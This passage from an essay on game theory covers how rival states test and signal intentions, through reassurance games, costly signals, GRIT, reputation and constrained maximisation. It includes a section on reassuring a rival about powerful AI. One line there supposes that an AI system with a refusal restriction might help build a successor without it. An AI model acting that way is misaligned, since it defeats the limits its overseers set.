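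Yoder and Haynes studied such deception in the laboratory by having 321 people, mostly undergraduates, play a two-round game in changing pairs. Some players had the payoffs of a security seeker, and others did best by exploiting a cooperative partner. Nobody knew their partner's type. Exploiters made more than 40% of the cooperative moves in the first round when it was worth a fifth as much as the second, but a little over 15% when it was worth twice as much.

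So a small friendly act proves little, but as the stakes rise, a hostile state has to give up bigger opportunities to keep looking frightened. While it does so, its rivals enjoy much of the benefit of a peaceful neighbour, and if they also have good defences, they can survive finding out the truth late. This reply works less well when one final prize, as superintelligence might be, is worth far more than everything before it, because a hostile state could then have reason to behave well for years while it waits for that prize.

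### Whether tragic spirals are rare

Kydd's later book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), raises a different objection. He argues that real security seekers can usually reassure each other, however little trust they start with. A security seeker and a hostile state both suffer if they cooperate and the other side takes advantage, but only the hostile state also gives up a chance to exploit its rival. So there should be a concession small enough for a frightened security seeker to risk but large enough that a hostile state would not copy it.

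If Kydd is right, most pairs of security seekers will escape their spiral, and the conflicts that last will usually involve at least one state that wants more than safety. He expects "tragic" spirals, those between two security seekers, to be "a small proportion of observed conflicts, especially as information improves". A government in a long conflict would then have reason to doubt that its rival was merely afraid.

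The laboratory results were less encouraging. When each player had a one-in-three chance of being a security seeker, pairs of security seekers ended in conflict 60–80% of the time, even at the middling stakes where reassurance should have worked best. Kydd's claim about proportions could still be true, because only one pair in nine would consist of two security seekers. If all the other pairs ended in conflict, tragic conflicts between security seekers would make up 7–9% of all conflicts.

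But the players in the experiment knew the true odds, whereas governments do not. Suppose 80% of states are security seekers, but each believes that only a third of the others are. If pairs of security seekers ended in conflict 70% of the time, as in the laboratory, these tragic cases would make up about 55% of all conflicts. So whether tragic spirals are rare depends on whether states are roughly as hostile as their rivals believe.

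Acemoglu and Wolitzky also object that Kydd's claim comes from a model in which the states meet only once, and that it need not hold when they meet repeatedly. Hidden misreadings, even very rare ones, can then trap two peaceful states in permanent conflict.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky's result depends on how far ahead states look. Reassurance works in Kydd's model because a state will take a risk now to be trusted later. Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that each state cares only about the current round, so it never makes a concession to earn trust for later rounds. Once both sides are building in every round, neither learns more about the other.

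## The case for testing the rival with signals and small steps

A state that assumes its rival is hostile, or assumes it is afraid, is acting without knowing the rival's motives. A third group of thinkers holds that a state can often discover those motives. Hostile states and security seekers want different things, so they should act differently when given the right choice. The difficulty is offering that choice without losing much if the rival turns out to be hostile.

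Statements of good intent are rarely enough, because they are easy to fake. The philosopher Sarita Rosenstock similarly explains in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) that an AI company's statement of ethical commitments signals good intent only if companies that make such statements tend to behave better than those that don't.

### What makes a signal credible

A costly signal is an act meant to reveal a state's type, because a state of another type would lose too much by doing the same. Game theorists say the signal separates the types if security seekers would send it and hostile states would not.

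An act can be very expensive and still fail this test. Suppose A tries to win B's trust by publicly burning money. If A is a security seeker, B's trust is worth 1 to it, because trust brings peace. If A is hostile, B's trust is worth 3, because A can then attack an unprepared neighbour. A security seeker would therefore burn up to 1 and a hostile state up to 3. Both types would be willing to burn 0.5, but only the hostile type would burn 2. There is no amount that only a security seeker would burn.

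A deposit works better. Suppose A hands 4 to a neutral country, which will return it unless A attacks B. This costs a security seeker nothing, since it has no plans to attack. A hostile A would gain 3 from its attack and lose the 4, so attacking no longer pays. What it does next depends on how it feels about peace:

- If peace is worth something to it, it will hand over the deposit and keep the peace. B will not have learned A's motives, but B will be safe.
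- If peace is worth less than nothing to it, perhaps because it expects B to overtake it, it will refuse to pay the deposit and so give itself away.

The bonfire costs A the same whatever A does afterwards, but A loses the deposit only if it does what B fears. Giving up an opportunity can work like a deposit. For example, a would-be invader gives up more by scrapping tanks that are useful mainly for invasion than a state that only wants to defend itself does.

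### Osgood's small steps

In the early 1960s the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed GRIT (graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction), a way for the United States to test the Soviet Union without waiting for a treaty. Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today* describes how it works. One side takes a conciliatory step on its own. The step is small and reversible enough not to endanger that side's security, but large enough to convince the rival that something has changed. If the rival responds with a comparable step, the first side takes a bigger one. If the rival does nothing, the first side can return to its earlier position having lost little.

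President Kennedy tried something like this in 1963 when he halted nuclear tests. The Soviet Union did the same, and the Limited Test Ban Treaty followed. Mikhail Gorbachev began a longer series of steps in the 1980s, including a halt to missile deployments in Europe and a unilateral moratorium on nuclear testing. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, Western governments balked at many of his ideas, but enough of them, especially West Germany, responded to make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible.

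Advocates of GRIT choose cases that ended well, and even these don't show that the rival was a security seeker. A self-interested Soviet Union could also have matched Kennedy's halt to nuclear testing if it thought both countries would be better off without the tests. Osgood's two conditions are in tension, because the easier a step is to reverse, the less a hostile state risks by copying it, and the less its copying reveals about its intentions.

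The other side may also refuse to take a step at face value, as Dulles did when Moscow announced its troop cuts in 1956. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* attributes many failures of cooperation to this kind of error, in which policy-makers misjudge the motives of a state whose aims are compatible with their own. One remedy it proposes is a series of agreements that each test the other side's good faith at limited risk.

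### How large the first step should be

Kydd's reassurance game expresses Osgood's advice mathematically. Two states choose between restraint and building, see what the other did, and then choose again. Each knows its own type but not the other's. The two rounds differ only in their stakes, and the game is used to calculate how high the stakes should be in the first.

In the version Yoder and Haynes based their experiment on, a security seeker gets 2 from mutual restraint and 1 from building alone. An exploiter, another name for the self-interested type, gets 1 from mutual restraint and 2 from building alone. Both types get −1 if they alone hold back and 0 if both sides build.

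Suppose each side thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is a security seeker. If they played only once, even a security seeker would build, because with these payoffs restraint is worthwhile only if that chance is at least one in two. Over two rounds, restraint can also earn trust. The table gives each type's expected total payoff over both rounds, assuming that other security seekers hold back at first, other exploiters build, and everyone takes a state that holds back to be a security seeker.

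| First-round stakes (second round = 1) | Security seeker holds back | Security seeker builds | Exploiter holds back | Exploiter builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | −0.33 | 2.00 |

When the stakes are 0.5, exploiters do better by holding back and waiting for the second round, so restraint is only weak evidence that a rival is a security seeker. When the stakes are 3, even security seekers are too afraid to hold back. When the stakes are 1, each type does best by revealing its type, so two security seekers can trust each other in the second round.

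Kydd is right that a suitable first step exists however little trust there is at the start, but the range of suitable steps may be tiny. If the chance *p* that the other side is a security seeker is below one half, the first-round stakes in this version must lie between 2*p* and 2*p*/(1 − 2*p*). When *p* is one in three, the range is 0.67 to 2. At 10% it is 0.20 to 0.25, and at 1% it is 0.0200 to 0.0204. A very suspicious government would have to choose the size of its first step almost exactly, without knowing the other side's payoffs.

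A first step of the right size might still fail. If each state expects the other to build in both rounds whatever happens, both will build. Kydd sets this outcome aside because he finds it unrealistic that states with enough trust to cooperate would settle on a race instead.

### The laboratory test

Yoder and Haynes tested the game on the 321 players introduced earlier. They varied the first-round stakes from one-fifth to twice the second-round stakes, and the chance that each player was a security seeker from one in three to two in three. After the first round, players guessed their partner's type and earned 50 cents if they were right.

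As Kydd predicted, when the first-round stakes were higher, exploiters copied restraint less often and players trusted a cooperative partner more. Pairs of security seekers were most likely to end up cooperating when the first-round stakes were moderate.

But security seekers cooperated far less often than the theory predicted. In 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust, two security seekers should always have cooperated in the second round. At the level of stakes where they cooperated most, they did so just over 40% of the time, averaged over the three levels of trust. Even when two players in three were security seekers, the rate never rose above 54%.

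Initial trust mattered more than Kydd had expected. When it was high, security seekers showed restraint more often in the first round, and pairs of them were significantly more likely to end up cooperating.

Part of the shortfall came from excessive suspicion. Even when security seekers would have earned more by holding back, given how people were actually playing, they built in the first round 43% of the time. With high trust and first-round stakes of 0.6, for example, players could expect to earn 91 cents if they held back and only 65 if they built. Those who built when they should have held back also judged their partners less accurately, guessing correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who held back. Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking is a habit of some people, whereas offensive realists believe that the situation forces it on everyone.

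Experienced leaders might do better than undergraduates. However, real rivals can misread each other's moves, and the players could not.

Andreoni et al. (2018) describe related earlier work with a prisoner's dilemma played twice, in which pairs earned most when about a third of the total stakes were in the first round. That is close to Yoder and Haynes's averaged results, in which the best first round made up 38% of the total.

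### Cooperation without knowing the rival's type

Two selfish states may also cooperate for a long time without ever learning each other's type. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* how a small doubt about the other's type can lead to such cooperation.

If two selfish players repeat a prisoner's dilemma a known number of times, both will defect in the last round, because they have no future cooperation to protect. Since nothing can change the last round, they have no reason to cooperate in the one before it either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both defect throughout. Yet people in experiments usually cooperate for a while, and earn more as a result.

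Kreps and his co-authors changed only B's beliefs, so that B now thinks there is a small chance that A is a reciprocator who plays tit-for-tat, holding back in the first round and then copying B's previous move. A is in fact selfish. But if A ever departs from tit-for-tat, B will know that A is selfish and both will build for the rest of the game, so A has a reputation to protect.

Take the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, in which building alone is worth 1.5, mutual restraint 1, mutual building 0 and lone restraint −1. Suppose 100 rounds remain, B held back in the previous round, and B thinks there is a 10% chance that A is a reciprocator.

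1. If A builds now, it gets at most 1.5 in this round and nothing afterwards.
2. If A goes on imitating a reciprocator, it can expect at least 4.3 over the remaining rounds.
3. B can expect at least 9 if it holds back until A first builds. If A is a reciprocator B gets 100, and if not, B loses at most 1.

So A keeps up the imitation. Kreps and colleagues proved that there is an upper limit on the number of rounds in which either side builds. The limit depends on the payoffs and on B's initial doubt, but not on the length of the game. With these numbers, both sides hold back until at most 73 rounds remain, leaving aside equilibria that both players could improve on. In a game of 1,000 rounds, they would cooperate for at least the first 927. If the chance of a reciprocator were only 1%, the theorem would guarantee cooperation only until 703 rounds remained. These limits are loose, so cooperation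 could last much longer.

Second-order beliefs can sustain cooperation even after B stops doubting that A is selfish. Suppose B knows that A is selfish, but A is not sure that B knows. A will keep playing tit-for-tat in the hope of fooling B, and B will pretend to be fooled because it profits from the cooperation.

However, the outcome depends on what kind of player B thinks the other side might be. Kreps and colleagues also considered a small chance that the other side "enjoys" mutual cooperation, which gives it the payoffs of a security seeker. Long cooperation was then possible but no longer certain, and only if each side had this doubt about the other. If only one side was unsure, both built throughout. A reciprocator holds back at first whatever it expects, but a security seeker that expects a race will join it.

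The theory supports cooperation better than it supports testing. Until near the end, a selfish A behaves exactly like a reciprocator, so B learns nothing from A's good conduct. This is a serious problem for B if the last round is worth more than all the others, but a minor one if each round is worth about the same, because B will have had many peaceful rounds before the breakdown.

Governments also seldom know which round is the last. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds makes cooperation possible, when the players have no doubt about each other's types.

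### Whether the reciprocators are real

Two economists, James Andreoni and John Miller, put the theory to a direct test. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared four groups, whose members each made 200 choices. A review of such experiments, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Online Appendix for Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, sets out the design:

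- "Partners" played twenty games of ten rounds each.
- "Strangers" played 200 single rounds with changing partners, so they could not build reputations.
- The third group played ten-round games in which there was a 50% chance that the partner was a computer playing tit-for-tat.
- The fourth did the same with a 0.1% chance of meeting the computer.

Players cooperated most when they had an even chance of meeting the computer and least when they were strangers. By the end of the session, more than 60% of players in every group except the strangers cooperated in the first round of a game. Cooperation in these groups stayed above 50% for at least six rounds and then fell below 10% in the last, as the reputation theory predicts. Partners also learned to cooperate for longer. On average, the first defection came before the second round in their first game and after the fifth round in their last.

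The strangers had no reputation to protect, and their cooperation fell below 30% in their last ten rounds, but it never stopped. Andreoni and Miller concluded that a significant number of people are "altruistic types" and that the reputations in their experiment were "well-deserved". The partners' group had only 14 players, though.

Later experiments support the existence of reciprocators more clearly than they support the theory about reputation. In an experiment by Mao and co-authors, described by Embrey and colleagues, 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. About 40% never defected first, even though this cost them money. In another experiment, Cox and co-authors showed some players their partner's past record. This should have reduced cooperation if cooperation depended on doubt about the partner's type, but cooperation rose.

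### Showing restraint with powerful AI

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers the same problem from the side of the state being tested, and discusses how the United States could pass a rival's test. Patell and Guest imagine that the United States is about to build AI that outperforms people at most or all intellectual tasks, which might give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to get its way against any rival indefinitely. A rival that expected the United States to use this power to destroy it as an independent state, which they call "trampling", might start a war to stop the project. The United States would therefore benefit from convincing the rival that it would not trample it.

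They consider four kinds of cost, following a classification by the political scientist Kai Quek.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that voters and allies would punish it for breaking | A dominant state may not care about its reputation |
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Building a military base abroad | An aggressive state would pay too |
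| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining that base | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Reducible | Now, with a refund if it keeps its promise | Assets in the hands of a third country | The deposit may be too small |

Sunk and installment costs fail for the same reason as the bonfire. Both an aggressive and a restrained United States would want to avoid a war before the AI was ready, but the aggressive one would gain more by avoiding it. Patell and Guest prove that any sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive type would also deter the restrained type.

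The other two costs can work if they exceed what an aggressive state would gain by using its advantage. In the basic model, however, they work without revealing motives, because both types of state accept the cost and then hold back. The types would behave differently only if the aggressive one preferred an early war to having an advantage it could not use, for instance because it feared its rival would catch up.

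One obstacle Patell and Guest describe is that power shifts. A penalty that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed, and foreign governments might no longer be able to punish it. One of their suggestions is to keep many AI chips in another country, where the United States could use them remotely but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. A dominant United States might try to take the chips back by force, so the host would have to act as soon as it saw an attack on the rival.

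The second obstacle, which Jervis and Mearsheimer also raised, is that a restrained state may become aggressive when its leaders change or its power grows. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival will refrain from war only if the chance of such a change is no greater than the harm from war divided by the harm from trampling. If war would do the rival 2 units of harm and trampling would do it 10, it would attack once it put the chance of a change above 20%, even if it were certain that the state's current leaders meant well.

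The two obstacles would matter less if the United States could make trampling impossible. Patell and Guest call measures of this kind foreclosure guarantees. American AI systems might lack the ability to design decisive weapons, or might refuse to do so whoever asked. Such a guarantee faces several problems:

- Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably.
- The rival would have to check the systems it knew about and also satisfy itself that there were no secret ones.
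- Ordinary scientific research by AI could still lead to weapons.
- A system with the restriction might help to build a successor without it.

Some weaker measures are available sooner. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how its AI systems should behave, give Congress more control over first strikes, or appoint officials with a record of restraint. Patell and Guest think no such measure would be enough alone, but several together might be. They also warn that some could backfire. New rules for weapons designed by AI, for example, might suggest that the United States expected to have such weapons soon.

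Patell and Guest's case for optimism depends on the rival's uncertainty. Hendrycks and Khoja hold that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence, and Patell and Guest agree that reassurance would be very difficult if the rival were sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. But a real rival would probably doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States would gain it, and that the United States would use it to trample the rival. The rival might also expect to catch up eventually, in which case American restraint would need to last only until then.

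These doubts can strongly affect whether a rival attacks. Suppose the rival in the last example thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible and, if it is, a 50% chance that the United States would get it. The rival would then attack only if it thought the United States more than 80% likely to use the advantage against it. Even modest evidence of restraint might keep its estimate below that level. But if AI progress raised both of those 50% chances to 90%, the threshold would fall to about 25%. Measures that had reassured the rival could then stop working just as the United States neared the advantage.

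## The case for keeping to principle whatever the rival does

A state may be unable to learn what its rival wants, because the rival may hide its motives well or testing them may be too dangerous. Some people therefore think a state should adopt restraints that don't depend on what it believes about its rival. For example, it might refuse to build a certain weapon or to be the first to break a treaty, even if breaking it would give it an advantage.

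The moral defence of this position is that some acts are wrong even if refusing to commit them means losing, which raises the separate question of when a side should accept defeat. The strategic defence, made by several philosophers and economists, is that players with principles can do better than players who always take the largest payoff on offer. In a long game, even a selfish player has reason to imitate a principled one, because it has a reputation to protect. These writers go further and argue that real principle can be an advantage even in a game played only once.

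### Unconditional and conditional principle

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 1 if it builds while its rival holds back, 2/3 if both hold back, 1/3 if both build, and 0 if it alone holds back. Because these payoffs are evenly spaced, holding back lowers a player's payoff by 1/3 and raises its rival's by 2/3, whatever the rival does.

A player that holds back on principle, whatever its rival does, scores lower in every game than it would by building. If 90% of its rivals hold back, it averages 0.60, while a player that always builds averages 0.93. If only 10% hold back, it averages 0.07 and the builder 0.40. It does worse still if rivals can see that it will always hold back, because a self-interested rival that might have hesitated then knows it can build safely.

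Even players that cooperate with each other may exploit an unconditional cooperator. The philosopher Peter Danielson studied this by treating players as computer programs that can read one another before they move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes two that did well. One, a version of the constrained maximiser, holds back if its rival would hold back in return. The other, a reciprocal cooperator, holds back only if the rival would do so in return and would otherwise build. With the payoffs above, the programs on the left would earn the following.

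| | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against a player that always builds | Against a constrained maximiser | Against a reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| **Always builds** | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| **Constrained maximiser** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The reciprocal cooperator has the highest total and the unconditional cooperator has the lowest. Few people would call the reciprocal cooperator principled, though, because it exploits any player that allows it to.

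Unconditional restraint works much better against a security seeker, which has no wish to exploit it. In the stag hunt used earlier, a state visibly committed to restraint gets 1 from a security seeker and −1 from a hostile or self-interested rival. A state that is visibly racing gets 0 from all three. Visible restraint is therefore better than a visible race if the rival is more than 50% likely to be a security seeker. A conditionally principled state that could tell its rivals apart would do better still, getting 1 from the security seeker and 0 from the others. If it can't tell them apart in time, it has to guess which kind of rival it faces.

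Making each side's conduct depend on the other's can also create a deadlock. If two players each adopt the rule "do whatever the other does", both may hold back or both may race, and the rule doesn't determine which. Two programs that each try to work out the other's move before choosing their own may run forever without choosing.

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

The best-known argument that conditional principle is rational is in the philosopher David Gauthier's *Morals by agreement* (1986). The book takes up a problem that Thomas Hobbes gave to a character called the Foole. It may be rational to make an agreement, but why keep it once breaking it is to your advantage?

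Gauthier answers by comparing two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever benefits it most, while a constrained maximiser will give up some of that benefit to keep to a fair arrangement, as long as it expects the others to do the same. Gauthier argues that the constrained maximiser can expect to do better overall, because it can take part in agreements that others would never trust a straightforward maximiser to keep.

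*Morals by Convention*, a thesis on Gauthier's theory, explains what makes a bargain fair. Each side first makes its largest claim, then gives up part of it. The bargain is fair if the biggest concession anyone makes, as a proportion of what they could have gained, is as small as possible, and if neither side reached its starting position by making the other worse off. Gauthier's example is a society in which masters offer to free their slaves on terms that favour the masters. The slaves would have reason to accept, but once free they would have no reason to keep the bargain.

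Two principled governments could therefore still end up racing. The leader might propose freezing the technology where it stands, and the other side might refuse because it thinks the leader got ahead unfairly.

Whether the constrained disposition benefits a player depends on how well players recognise each other. Suppose a share *r* of players are constrained maximisers and the rest are straightforward maximisers.

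- When two constrained maximisers meet, there is a chance *p* that they recognise each other and both hold back. Otherwise both build.
- When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, there is a chance *q* that it mistakes its rival for one of its own kind and holds back. The rival then exploits it. Otherwise both build.
- Two straightforward maximisers always build.

Every player starts from the 1/3 it would get in a mutual race. A constrained maximiser gains another 1/3 with probability *rp* and loses its 1/3 with probability (1 − *r*)*q*. A straightforward maximiser gains 2/3 with probability *rq*. The constrained maximiser therefore does better if

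*rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3 > 2*rq*/3,

which simplifies to *p*/*q* > (*r* + 1)/*r*.

| Share of constrained maximisers (*r*) | How many times larger *p* must be than *q* | Highest tolerable *q* if recognition is certain (*p* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 47% |
| 50% | 3 | 33% |
| 10% | 11 | 9% |
| 1% | 101 | 1% |

For example, suppose half of all players are constrained maximisers and they recognise each other 60% of the time. If straightforward maximisers fool them 10% of the time, constrained maximisers have an average payoff of 0.42 and straightforward maximisers 0.37. If the rate of deception rises to 30%, the averages are 0.38 and 0.43, so keeping to principle is no longer the better strategy.

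The condition also makes it hard for a principled disposition to spread when few players have it. If *p* is five times *q*, constrained maximisers do better only once they make up more than a quarter of all players, so the first few to adopt the disposition would lose by it.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improves the argument by allowing for accidental exploitation, which can happen when one constrained maximiser recognises another that does not recognise it. (With the payoffs used here, this leaves the condition unchanged if *p* is the chance that one recognises the other.) His main criticism is that the argument may apply only to a lone newcomer joining a population that follows fixed rules. If the others are rational too, they are also choosing their dispositions, so the newcomer can't treat *r* as given.

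If *p* is five times *q*, everyone has reason to adopt principle when they expect it to be common and to avoid it when they expect it to be rare. Gauthier's argument thus turns a prisoner's dilemma about how to act into something like a stag hunt about what character to have. This is progress because mutual principle is now a stable outcome, but a player still has to trust that others will choose it.

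### Being principled and only seeming so

One objection is that a player gains from looking principled whether or not it is, so it would do best to win the other side's trust and then cheat.

Gauthier replies that this doesn't work reliably because people are at least "translucent", meaning that others can predict their intentions fairly well, though not perfectly. Someone who plans to cheat is more likely to arouse suspicion than someone who doesn't, so the best way to seem trustworthy is to be trustworthy. In the terms used above, Gauthier is claiming that *p* is well above *q*. This reply depends on how well people can detect lies. If cheats raised *q* from 10% to 30% in the earlier example by practising, pretending would become the better policy.

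A subtler cheat might adopt the principle sincerely and drop it at the decisive moment. Gauthier's defence against this, set out in MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, is that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. Someone who intends to abandon the principle later has never really acquired it.

Even if it is rational to have a disposition, it may not be rational to act on it. A government may be safer if it is disposed to answer a nuclear attack in kind, because the disposition deters attackers. But once the missiles have landed, retaliation might achieve nothing except more deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same doubt about conditional strategies, where it is unclear why a player should expect its rival to carry out an intention that the rival could gain by ignoring.

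Danielson's programs avoid the problem because their rules are fixed. The encyclopedia suggests that transparent agents may do better by binding themselves irrevocably to a rule than by deciding afresh each time. Patell and Guest's foreclosure guarantees, which would make certain uses of AI impossible, are an attempt to bind a state in a similar way. But once a state has made one kind of cheating impossible, it no longer needs principles to refrain from it.

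### A conscience that others can see

David Hume described two farmers who need each other's help. One farmer's corn is ripe today and the other's will be ripe tomorrow. If the second farmer helps today, the first has no selfish reason to return the favour. The second foresees this and refuses, and both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security".

A farmer whose neighbours knew he had a conscience would escape this trap. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, asks when a selfish person would choose to have a conscience. A blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but being known to blush can be a great advantage in situations that require trust. Frank's model deals with cases in which people need to commit themselves to acts that will later look unattractive. A conscience can bind them to those acts because it changes what they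 want to do when the time comes.

The advantage depends on how well others can detect honesty and on how common it is. Suppose a farmer who gets help earns 2/3 if he returns it and 1 if he doesn't, while one who gets no help earns 1/3. His neighbour, who must decide first, earns 1/3 if he refuses to help. If he helps, he earns 2/3 if the farmer returns the help and 0 if the farmer doesn't. So the neighbour will help only if the farmer is more than 50% likely to be honest. Suppose also that 80% of honest farmers look honest, but so do 20% of cheats.

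- If half of all farmers are honest, those who look honest are 80% likely to be so, and neighbours help only them. Honest farmers average 0.60 and cheats 0.47, so a conscience pays.
- If fewer than 20% are honest, even a farmer who looks honest is more likely to be a cheat. Nobody gets help, and a conscience brings no benefit.
- If more than 80% are honest, neighbours help everyone, including those who look dishonest. Cheats then earn 1 and honest farmers 0.67.

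In this example, honesty is an advantage only while people have reason to check for it. If it becomes too common, they stop checking and cheats prosper. This result is weaker than the claim that honesty is always the best policy, and it suggests that honest people and cheats might coexist indefinitely.

### When like meets like

A player that has no way to tell whether its rival is principled may still have some reason to hold back if the rival resembles it. In the extreme case, the rival is an exact replica and reaches the same decision. The only possible outcomes are then mutual restraint and a mutual race, so restraint seems better. With the payoffs above, a player following this reasoning would hold back if it thought the rival more than 75% likely to make the same choice.

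Critics answer that the player's choice does not cause the rival's, and that building yields 1/3 more whatever the rival has decided. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the dispute closely resembles the one over Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to judge a choice by what it is evidence for or only by what it causes. Both views still have committed defenders.

In *Homo Moralis*, the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull (2013) reach a related result without needing anyone to reason in this way. They ask which preferences would survive in a large population where people meet in pairs and those who earn higher payoffs spread. Each person knows only their own preferences. Their result depends on the index of assortativity, σ (sigma), which is roughly the chance that someone with a new and very rare set of preferences will meet someone else who has them. σ is 0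 if people meet purely at random, and 1/2 for siblings who each inherit their values from one parent or the other.

Suppose everyone builds and earns 1/3, and a few people who always hold back join the population. If the newcomers meet each other 60% of the time, they average 0.40 and spread. If they meet each other only 40% of the time, they average 0.27 and die out. The newcomers don't have to recognise each other, so holding back on principle can spread even when it starts out rare.

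Alger and Weibull find that the preferences most resistant to invasion mix selfishness with morality. Someone with these preferences, whom they call *homo moralis*, chooses an action *x* against a partner's action *y* to maximise

(1 − κ) × (own payoff from *x* against *y*) + κ × (own payoff if both chose *x*).

Here κ (kappa) is the person's degree of morality. At 0 the person is purely selfish, and at 1 the person does what would be best if everyone did it, whatever the partner does. In a prisoner's dilemma like this one, a κ of 1 means unconditional restraint. Evolution favours a κ equal to σ.

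A moderate degree of morality may not change anyone's behaviour. Alger and Weibull give the example of business graduates who learn new ethics from a teacher. If a class has 100 students, 40 absorb the teaching, and half of all partnerships are between classmates, σ is about 0.2. In the prisoner's dilemma above, people cooperate only if κ is more than 0.5, so partners who were 20% moral would still cheat each other. In a version with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2, players always cheat up to a κ of 1/4, then mix cheating and cooperation until κ reaches 2/3, and always cooperate from there.

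Full morality does not always help other people either. In another of their examples, two people both get nothing if they make the same choice, but if they choose differently, one gets 2 and the other 1. A fully moral visitor to a country where everyone makes the first choice would toss a coin, since that would be best if everyone did it. A selfish visitor would always make the second choice, which would leave both sides better off than the coin toss would. A rule designed for everyone to follow can do badly when others follow a different one.

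*Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists*, a reply to Alger and Weibull, gives a counterexample to their central result and a way to repair it. The reply also shows that the result fails if players can settle on outcomes in which they randomise or take different roles. So there is some doubt about exactly which preferences evolution would favour, even in the large populations Alger and Weibull modelled.

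The three theories need quite different things for principle to pay.

| Theory | What players can see of each other's character | How players meet |
|---|---|---|
| Gauthier | Enough to recognise fellow constrained maximisers much more often than cheats fool them | Similar types need not meet more often than chance |
| Frank | Imperfect but useful signs of honesty | People can choose whom to trust |
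| Alger and Weibull | Nothing | Similar types meet more often than chance, and nobody chooses a partner |

### From populations to technology races

A technology race has few players, often two countries or a handful of companies, and they cannot choose their rivals. A visibly conscientious farmer can look for a neighbour who values that trait, but the United States cannot choose to race a country other than China.

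Alger and Weibull's theory transfers least well to rivalry between states. Their simple model predicts some morality within groups and none between them when people can see which group others belong to, and they mention nationality as one possible dividing line. Their main result also depends on a very large population. They note that in a finite one, a rare type may meet its own kind less often than expected by chance. With only two states, a lone principled state always faces an unprincipled rival, so the index of assortativity is −1, its lowest possible value. Any selection between the two would favour whichever did better, so it would always favour a state that exploited its rival.

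Evolution is also a poor guide because states do not compete and reproduce over many generations. A government's character can change at the next election, long before selection could have any effect. Evolution might explain why individual leaders and their publics have moral feelings, but that would not show that their governments gain by acting on those feelings.

Gauthier's argument fits a race between two states better, because it is about choosing a disposition and does not depend on natural selection. The share *r* becomes the probability that the rival is a constrained maximiser. For constraint to be rational, a government that puts this at 10% would need to be 11 times as likely to achieve mutual recognition with a principled rival as to be fooled by an unprincipled one. The rival's beliefs about the government also matter, because the rival will hold back only if it thinks the government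 is principled, and a government with secret programmes may struggle to convince it.

Scholars disagree about how well states can recognise each other's principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that firms and countries may be more transparent than individuals, since they may have to deliberate in public before they act. Rosato takes nearly the opposite view, because only a handful of people know a government's plans for using force. Both could be right about different decisions. A legislature has to ban a weapon openly, but a government can build one in secret without holding a debate. Governments can also choose much of what outsiders see, while individuals cannot easily control signs such as blushing.

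Higher stakes may be an even greater problem. The condition (*r* + 1)/*r* came from a game in which a player who holds back alone loses only 1/3 compared with a mutual race. If half of all rivals are principled, *p* must be at least 3 times *q*. If the loss were ten times as large, the required ratio would rise to 12, and at a hundred times, to 102. At that ratio, even a state that always recognised a principled rival would have to trust unprincipled ones less than 1% of the time.

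A decisive final round is also where principle would make the most difference. A selfish player no longer has a reputation to protect, whereas a constrained maximiser will still hold back if it expects its rival to. But as in the repeated games described earlier, a state could not tell from its rival's past good conduct which kind of player it was facing.

Inspections could help principled states recognise each other. But if they were good enough to catch a violation before the violator benefited, a self-interested state would comply too, and its rival would not need to know whether it had principles. If outsiders could see almost nothing, principled states could not recognise each other. The strategic case for conditional principle is therefore strongest when states can learn something about each other's character but cannot reliably stop each other from cheating.

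None of this gives a state a reason to hold back against a rival it knows will exploit its restraint. Gauthier's constrained maximiser and Danielson's two successful programs would all build against such a rival. A state that still refused to build would have to justify that on moral grounds.

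## When a wrong belief about a rival changes the outcome

A state that restrains itself on principle will hold back whatever its rival does, and a hostile state will build regardless. Either could be badly wrong about what its rival wants and still act exactly as it would with perfect information.

Stein argues that a wrong belief about a rival's preferences can change a player's choice only if the player's best choice depends on what the rival does. Otherwise, the belief changes only what the player expects to happen. He first made this point in a 1982 article and built a theory on it in *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990).

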